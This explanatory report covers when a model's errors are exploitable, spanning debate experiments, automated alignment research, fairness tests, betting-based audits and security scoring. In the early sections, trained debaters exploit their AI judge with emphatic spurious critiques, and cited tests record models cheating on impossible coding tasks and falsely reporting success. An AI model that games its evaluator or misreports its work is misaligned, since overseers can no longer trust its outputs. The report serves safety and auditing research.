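The judge became easier to exploit when the researchers prevented it from reasoning at length. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique then offset most of this effect. The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers at the start of training, but Alice soon stopped following this instruction because solving the problems earned more reward.

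Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters in which Bob insisted that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, the judge sided with them on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The limit prevented this, but it may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

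Debate therefore reduced the harm from the judge's errors but did not remove the errors themselves. Mathematics is a favourable test, since a critic can point to a step that is plainly wrong. On a question of taste or policy, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### Arguments that survive a judge's mistakes

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed a way to allow for a judge's systematic errors in debate. They consider debates that break a hard question into smaller ones, some of which a human judge answers. The judge's random mistakes average out over enough questions, but if the judge is always wrong about certain questions, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

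They assume that the human answers a question drawn from a probability distribution μ incorrectly with at most a small probability ε, but that nobody knows which questions the human gets wrong. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a set of questions with total probability at most ε under μ. If the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.

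Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the human on 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob will overrule it. If it depends on a majority of 300 questions, and the human supports Alice on all of them, Bob can change at most 100 and Alice still wins. In general, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement would survive any set of errors of that size, so Bob doesn't need to know where the human is really wrong.

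The guarantee depends on the choice of μ. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If half of the debaters' questions come from that 1%, people will be wrong at least half the time. The classifier that failed on images with a yellow square had the same weakness. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

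Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would reject the human's answer. A tester can sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't reject too many. But the copy would need to have planned its rejections for the whole debate in advance, and the proposal doesn't solve that problem. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee remains when the debaters have limited computing power.

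Commenters asked how to measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and comparing their answers with the usual ones. Another suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. This finds the most error the system can tolerate, which may be less than people actually make.

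Another commenter doubted that many important statements have arguments this robust. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program will ever stop running, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. The answers relevant to this program may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Bob could then overrule all of them while staying within the limit, and Alice would lose even when the statement is true. The method is much less useful when everything depends on a narrow subject than when many different questions support the same conclusion.

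### Undetected errors in automated research

Irving also co-authored *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that if AI systems did most of the research on making AI safe, their work could contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

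Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding whether good behaviour in an experiment means that a more capable model will behave well in use. If developers train AI systems to do research using people's approval of such judgements, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that people don't catch.

Review alone has a similar effect. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 80 are easy to spot and 20 are hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. After review, 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones remain, so the hard errors' share has risen from a fifth to more than two thirds. Training on the reviewers' verdicts could raise it further.

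Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that are harder to find than those in human research. AI systems may make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They may also produce more work than reviewers can check carefully, or arguments that no human can follow.

People can also introduce errors when they combine results that are each reasonable. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Shared weaknesses like this are more likely when systems share training data and methods, or when reviewers share biases. Debate doesn't yet solve this, because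 existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Scientists usually discover their mistakes when later experiments or real use go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think this is too dangerous a way to learn that a very powerful system is unsafe. They rely mostly on argument rather than measurement, and they acknowledge that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. In one experiment they propose, an AI system would hide errors in a set of research papers and a second team, with AI help, would try to find them. Because the researchers would know where the errors were, they could count how many each method of review missed.

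## Tests for whether an error pattern is exploitable

Reviewers who find an error have to decide whether an adversary could exploit it. The experiments on repeated errors, data slices, altered inputs and trained opponents suggest that exploitation requires five conditions. This report drew the list from those results, and it is not an accepted standard.

| Condition | Statistic | Control | Result that would refute it |
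|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence: the error comes back | Repeat rate on the same input, or error rate on new inputs from the same slice | Error rate on ordinary inputs of the same kind | The two rates are about equal |
| Discovery: the adversary can find the pattern within budget | Share of independent searches that find it, and their median cost | The same budget spent on ordinary inputs | Every search open to the adversary costs more than the budget |
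| Reach: the adversary can cause the error or wait for it | Error rate after the adversary's change, or how often the error occurs unprompted | The same inputs without the change | The change makes no difference, and the error is too rare to wait for |
| Profit: the expected gain exceeds the cost | Average gain minus cost, after all other safeguards | The same adversary's profit without the pattern | The average profit is zero or less |
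| Duration: the opening lasts long enough to use | Number of uses before the owner closes it | The same attack on a frozen copy of the system | It closes before the adversary has recovered the cost of the search |

Discovery is the hardest condition to refute, because someone may search in a way that the testers didn't try. Adversaries who can retry easily may also benefit from random errors, but then they are exploiting the error rate and don't need a pattern.

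### A worked example

Suppose a company buys used phones through an app. Sellers upload a photograph, and the app offers $200 if a model classifies the screen as intact and $80 if it classifies the screen as cracked. A reseller with a stock of cracked phones, worth $80 each, would like the model to miss the cracks. The company hires testers to play the reseller.

The testers start with 20 photographs in which the model missed a crack and upload each one again. The model misses 18 of the cracks a second time, a repeat rate of 90%. It misses only 5% of cracks in ordinary photographs, so the errors recur.

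Next, five testers who know only what a seller would know search for a pattern. Four of them find that the model often misses cracks when the screen shows a plain white picture. Their median cost is $700 in working time. Five other testers spend the same time uploading ordinary photographs and find no pattern. To check that the white picture causes the errors, the testers photograph 100 cracked phones twice, once with the screen white and once with it dark. The model misses 40 cracks when the screen is white and 5 when it is dark.

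An offer of $200 doesn't guarantee a profit, because the company inspects half of the phones for which it has offered that price. If nobody inspects the phone, the reseller gains $120. If an inspector finds the crack, the company returns the phone and charges $20 for postage. The expected gain from each $200 offer is therefore

0.5 × $120 − 0.5 × $20 = $50

Each photograph costs $2 in labor. With a white screen, the reseller's expected profit is 0.40 × $50 − $2 = $18 per phone. With a dark screen, it is 0.05 × $50 − $2 = $0.50. The 40% estimate comes from only 100 phones, and the true rate could plausibly be from 31% to 50%, which would make the white-screen profit between about $13 and $23 per phone.

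At $18 per phone, the reseller needs 39 phones to recover the $700 spent on the search. Inspectors catch one in five of the phones the reseller photographs (0.40 × 0.5). If the company closes the account after five catches, the reseller will on average have tried 25 phones and lost $250. If it waits for ten, the reseller will on average have tried 50 phones and made $200 (50 × $18 − $700). A reseller who can then open a new account doesn't have to pay for the search again and can expect another $900, so the company has to fix the weakness as well as close the account.

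### Exploitable by whom?

A formal version of the definition of exploitability covers a whole class of adversaries. Let 𝒜 be a class of adversaries, each with a strategy a for choosing inputs, possibly in response to the model's earlier answers. If G(a) is what the strategy gains and C(a) is what it costs, including the search, the model's errors are exploitable by 𝒜 if

E[G(a) − C(a)] > 0 for some strategy a in 𝒜

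The expectation E averages over chance events, such as which phones the company inspects. Adding strategies to the class can make safe errors exploitable, but not the reverse. For example, sellers with their own cameras can use the white picture, but sellers who have to use a company kiosk that photographs every phone while it is switched off can't.

Strategies in the class also have to start from what the adversary knows and include the work of learning the rest. "Display a white picture" was a profitable strategy before anyone had thought of it. If the class included every strategy that someone could write down, the test would ignore the effort of discovery, and almost any model with an error would count as exploitable.

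### Looking for patterns left in the errors

Several definitions from fairness research describe models whose errors contain no pattern that a given class of tests can find. They are easiest to understand as rules about prices. Suppose a lender predicts each borrower's probability of default, and an outsider can buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if a particular borrower defaults, at a price equal to the lender's prediction. If the predictions for some group are too low, the outsider can profit by buying contracts on that group.

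Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a model multiaccurate for a class of tests 𝒞 if every test c in the class satisfies

E[c(x) × (f(x) − y)] ≤ α

Here f(x) is the prediction for borrower x, y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and α is a small tolerance. The test c gives each borrower a number c(x) between −1 and 1. In the loan example, the left-hand side is the average profit of an outsider who sells c(x) contracts on each borrower, or buys them when c(x) is negative.

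Suppose the lender predicts a 10% default rate for everyone. Half of the borrowers live in the north, where 5% default, and half in the south, where 15% do. The prediction is right on average, but an outsider who buys a contract on every southern borrower pays 10 cents per contract and gets back 15 on average. The profit averages 2.5 cents across all borrowers, so the model isn't multiaccurate with a tolerance of 1 cent if the class includes a test for region.

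To test for an exploitable error pattern, Kim and colleagues train a simple model to predict another model's errors from a small labelled sample. If it can predict errors on fresh data, some pattern remains, and their algorithm corrects the original model and searches again. When they applied this to a program that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the program became more accurate for minority groups, although the algorithm did not receive group labels.

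Multicalibration, a stricter test from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), requires predictions to be right on average among the members of each group who received the same prediction. Suppose the lender now predicts 5% for the north, 10% for half of the south and 20% for the other half, although 15% of borrowers in each southern half default. The average prediction for the south is right, so a test of regional averages finds no error. But an outsider who buys only the southern contracts priced at 10 cents gains an average of 5 cents on each.

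In the paper's example, a lender learns little about a poor community and gives everyone in it the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. The prediction is right for the community on average but too low for its qualified members, so they don't get loans. A multicalibrated lender must make accurate predictions for those members if some test in the class can identify them.

The class can't include every possible test, because a model would have to predict every outcome exactly to pass them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, even for limited classes, learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as finding rules that predict noisy labels slightly better than chance, a standard problem in learning theory. A defender may therefore need much more computing power to protect against more complex tests.

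### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Another approach is to check whether anyone can tell the model's predictions from reality. Take the lender's records and replace each real outcome with a simulated one, so that a borrower with a 10% prediction defaults with probability 10%. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, call the predictions outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in it satisfies

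|P(A = 1 on a real record) − P(A = 1 on a simulated record)| ≤ ε

One possible test returns 1 for southern borrowers who had a 10% prediction and defaulted. Southern borrowers with that prediction are a quarter of all borrowers, and 15% of them default, so the test returns 1 on 3.75% of real records (0.25 × 0.15) and 2.5% of simulated ones (0.25 × 0.10). The predictions fail if ε is below the difference, 0.0125.

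Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for a test. The first provides only the borrowers and their outcomes. The second adds the model's predictions for those borrowers, the third adds queries to the model about any borrower, and the fourth adds the model's code. They prove that the definition is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy when the test has no access to predictions and to multicalibration when it does.

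A model must be much larger to pass tests that can query it. If the tests are programs of size s, a model of size proportional to s/ε² is enough for the two lower levels, where tests cannot make queries. For tests that make q queries, Dwork and colleagues' construction needs a model of size about s times q raised to a power that grows with 1/ε². They prove that much of this increase is unavoidable under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a model instead of seeing only its past predictions. A lender's model may look fine in old records but still have errors that an attacker can find by querying it.

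### Testing by betting

The imaginary contracts also lead to a practical test. A tester starts with $1 and bets against the lender's predictions, one loan at a time. After loan n, the tester's capital is

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ)

where pₙ is the predicted probability of default, yₙ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and sₙ is the number of contracts the tester bought. The tester must choose sₙ before seeing the outcome and can never risk going into debt.

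*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives two requirements for a game like this: no betting strategy should make money systematically if the predictions are right, and some strategy should make money in the long run if they are wrong. When the predictions are right, the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 5% under any strategy, so the tester can check after every loan and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually get a significant result by chance.

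The lender predicts that 10% of the southern borrowers will default. A tester who suspects that the true rate is 15% can start with $1 and bet so that each default multiplies the capital by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 and each repayment multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. If 45 of 300 borrowers default, the capital grows to about $39, which is strong evidence against the predictions. If only 30 default, as the lender predicted, it shrinks to about 4 cents.

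*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) recommends reporting the factor by which the bets multiplied the stake. A factor of 5 might deserve attention, and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Testers can also bet their capital from one study in the next. Twenty rounds that each multiply it by 1.2 turn $1 into $38.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses such a game to check whether a model gives two groups the same average prediction. In each round, the auditor draws one person from each group and bets on which prediction will be higher. The method worked on credit default, census and insurance claim records, including when the owner retrained the model during the audit.

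A successful bettor has shown that the errors follow a pattern, but may not have found a way to make real money. The bets use imaginary contracts that have no fees and that the lender never refuses to sell. A real adversary has to turn the mispricing into cash, for example by taking out loans and not repaying them.

### When the adversary changes the inputs

Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability all assume a fixed distribution of inputs, which an adversary may be able to change. Suppose a lender predicts a 10% default rate for a group that makes up 1% of borrowers, but the group's true rate is 60%. If a contract pays $1 when a borrower defaults and is priced at the predicted rate, buying contracts on this group earns an average of 50 cents each. Averaged over all borrowers, the gain is only half a cent, so the model passes a multiaccuracy test with a tolerance of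 1 cent.

A dishonest broker now recruits members of this group until they make up half of all applicants. The average mispricing rises from half a cent to 25 cents. If each loan is for $1,000 and the lender loses all of it in a default, its unexpected loss rises from $5 to $250 per loan. Multicalibration has the same weakness because it covers only groups above some minimum size.

Predictions that are exactly right for every group would stay right if the sizes of the groups changed, but an adversary can also change borrowers' features. If a southern borrower registers a northern address, the lender predicts a 5% chance of default, although the borrower's chance is still 15%. Biggio and colleagues' model of data under attack covers both kinds of change, since an adversary can alter both the features of malicious inputs and their proportion in the data.

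The betting game doesn't require cases to come from a fixed distribution. *Defensive forecasting* describes a version in which the next case can be anything and the forecaster sees it before giving a probability. A tester who wins by betting on borrowers chosen by a dishonest broker has still shown that the predictions are wrong. But failing to win on last year's borrowers reveals little about the ones a broker will recruit next year.

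### What a failed search can tell us

A tester can show that a model is exploitable by finding one working exploit, as long as they repeat it enough to rule out luck and account for all the resources it uses. Failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that the model is unexploitable, because another search might succeed.

The calculation that put an upper limit of 3% on the error rate after 100 clean runs also applies to attacks. If a method fails in 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). This limit applies only to the method tested. If testers photograph 300 cracked phones from unusual angles and the model spots every crack, they still don't know whether it would miss cracks on a white screen.

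The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 photographs show only ten phones, and the model's answer depends entirely on the phone, the testers have in effect made only ten attempts. They can then be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 26%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much a success earns and how much an attempt costs. The reseller gains $50 from a successful photograph and spends $2 on each attempt, so a method must succeed 4% of the time to break even. After 74 independent failures, the company can be 95% confident that the method loses money. If a success were worth $10,000, a method that worked once in 5,000 attempts would break even, and the company would need about 15,000 failures to be equally confident that the method loses money.

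Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply betting to searches in which the auditor chooses each test based on the results so far. They test two opposing claims. The first is that the model reaches a minimum average score on every group that makes up at least a certain share of inputs. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a stated budget. Evidence against the first claim shows that the model has a weakness, while evidence against the second shows only that the model passed this audit.

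For example, suppose the minimum score is 80% and the auditor suspects that the model is only 60% accurate on some group. Each wrong answer doubles the auditor's capital (0.4/0.2), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6/0.8). After eight wrong answers and eight right ones, $1 has become $25.60, which is enough to reject the claim that the model meets the minimum at the 5% level. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

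They also prove that a passed audit can show that the model has no failing group, but only in the limit of an unlimited budget and with a search guaranteed to find any failing group that exists. They warn auditors with weaker searches not to claim this. Even the ideal audit covers only groups above the minimum size and requires the auditor to draw inputs at random from each group, but an attacker can use a single input that belongs to no large failing group.

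### How security organisations describe these weaknesses

Security teams often have to rank vulnerabilities without knowing who will attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS, 2023) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its exploitability metrics record whether an attack can work over a network, has to get around defences, depends on particular conditions, requires special privileges or requires another person to do something.

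Most of these metrics concern reach. CVSS leaves out discovery, since analysts must assume that the attacker already knows everything about the vulnerability. It can record that an attack may need several attempts, but not how many, so an attack that works 40% of the time can get the same rating as one that works 0.1% of the time. It also excludes financial losses, which users have to consider separately. It allows for change over time, since users can lower a score when nobody has exploited the vulnerability or published a way to do so.

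In the current US taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker and classify attacks by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle. Each kind of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model. Testers can use the taxonomy to specify which adversary they have in mind, but not to determine whether an attack would be worthwhile for the attacker. Each organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept.

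In March 2020, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published a notice about adversarial examples. It describes a vulnerability in the algorithm itself, whereas such notices usually concern a flaw in a particular product, and it applies to any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. One example in the notice is a closed-road test in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

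The notice describes the impact as wide-ranging but displays a score of 0 because CERT/CC left the CVSS fields blank. A score would be hard to assign because the harm depends on what the classifier does, and an attack can take anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. By this standard, almost every neural network that classifies images is vulnerable. Whether a network's errors are exploitable in the economic sense depends on where it is used.

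### When robust training costs more than it saves

The phone company could train its model on photographs with white screens and other tricks. It could also ask sellers to switch the phone off first, which would cut the reseller's profit from $18 to 50 cents per phone. Or it could inspect 85% of the phones it offers $200 for, and the reseller would lose $1.60 on each phone.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should prefer such controls. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on honest inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary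 model, and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, robust training breaks even when

z = A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if training it costs nothing extra. Suppose robust training lowers accuracy by half a percentage point and adds 1 cent to the cost of each prediction. The robust model is then worth using only if each error costs more than $2.22 (0.01/(0.0095 − 0.005)).

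Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported attacks and found that ordinary security measures would often have been enough to stop them. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have made this much harder. Companies can also limit who may query a model, retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its answers. If the checkers can recognise attacks and find none in 300 randomly chosen inputs, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs are attacks.

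The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest borrower who got a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a criminal may have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example can be up to 8.7 percentage points less accurate and still break even. If it costs 100 times as much, the model can be up to 48 points less accurate.

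The share of attacks, p, can also change. A company may see few attacks because nobody has found a profitable one yet, and p could rise quickly once someone does. Raff and colleagues accept that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies improve their other defences. They recommend robust training for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on. They also discuss an antivirus product that attackers could study on their own computers. Robust training was one of the few defences available for that product.

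CERT/CC recommends both adversarial training and ordinary layers of defence for models exposed to attackers, but warns that adversarial training makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Simpler controls also need testing because they can create new weaknesses, as KataGo's rule against early passing did. The case for relying on these controls is strongest when the owner can see losses quickly and respond before they grow, and weakest when a single successful attack would be disastrous or the owner may never notice the error.

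### Three patterns compared

The table applies the five conditions to invented package names, the ring weakness in Go programs and small changes to images.

| Condition | Invented package names | Go weakness | Small image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Yes: many names return whenever someone repeats the prompt | Yes: the same opponent wins most games against the same version | Yes: a fixed network gives the same answer to the same altered file |
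| Discovery | Yes: about $11 per name shared by five models | Yes, with a fraction of the target's training compute; people can then copy the method | Usually easy with the network's weights, harder with queries alone |
| Reach | The attacker registers the name and waits, but can't register every name | Yes: the opponent steers the game towards a ring | Yes for uploaded files, less certain through a camera |
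| Profit | Likely but unmeasured: nobody knows how many people install without checking | Yes if the goal is to win games; no evidence of financial gain | Depends on the use; a visible change or another kind of attack may cost less |
| Duration | Unclear: registries remove malware they detect, but models may keep recommending the name | Yes: new opponents won many games against each repaired version | Often survives retraining if it uses a fragile feature, but not if it uses a bug in one network |
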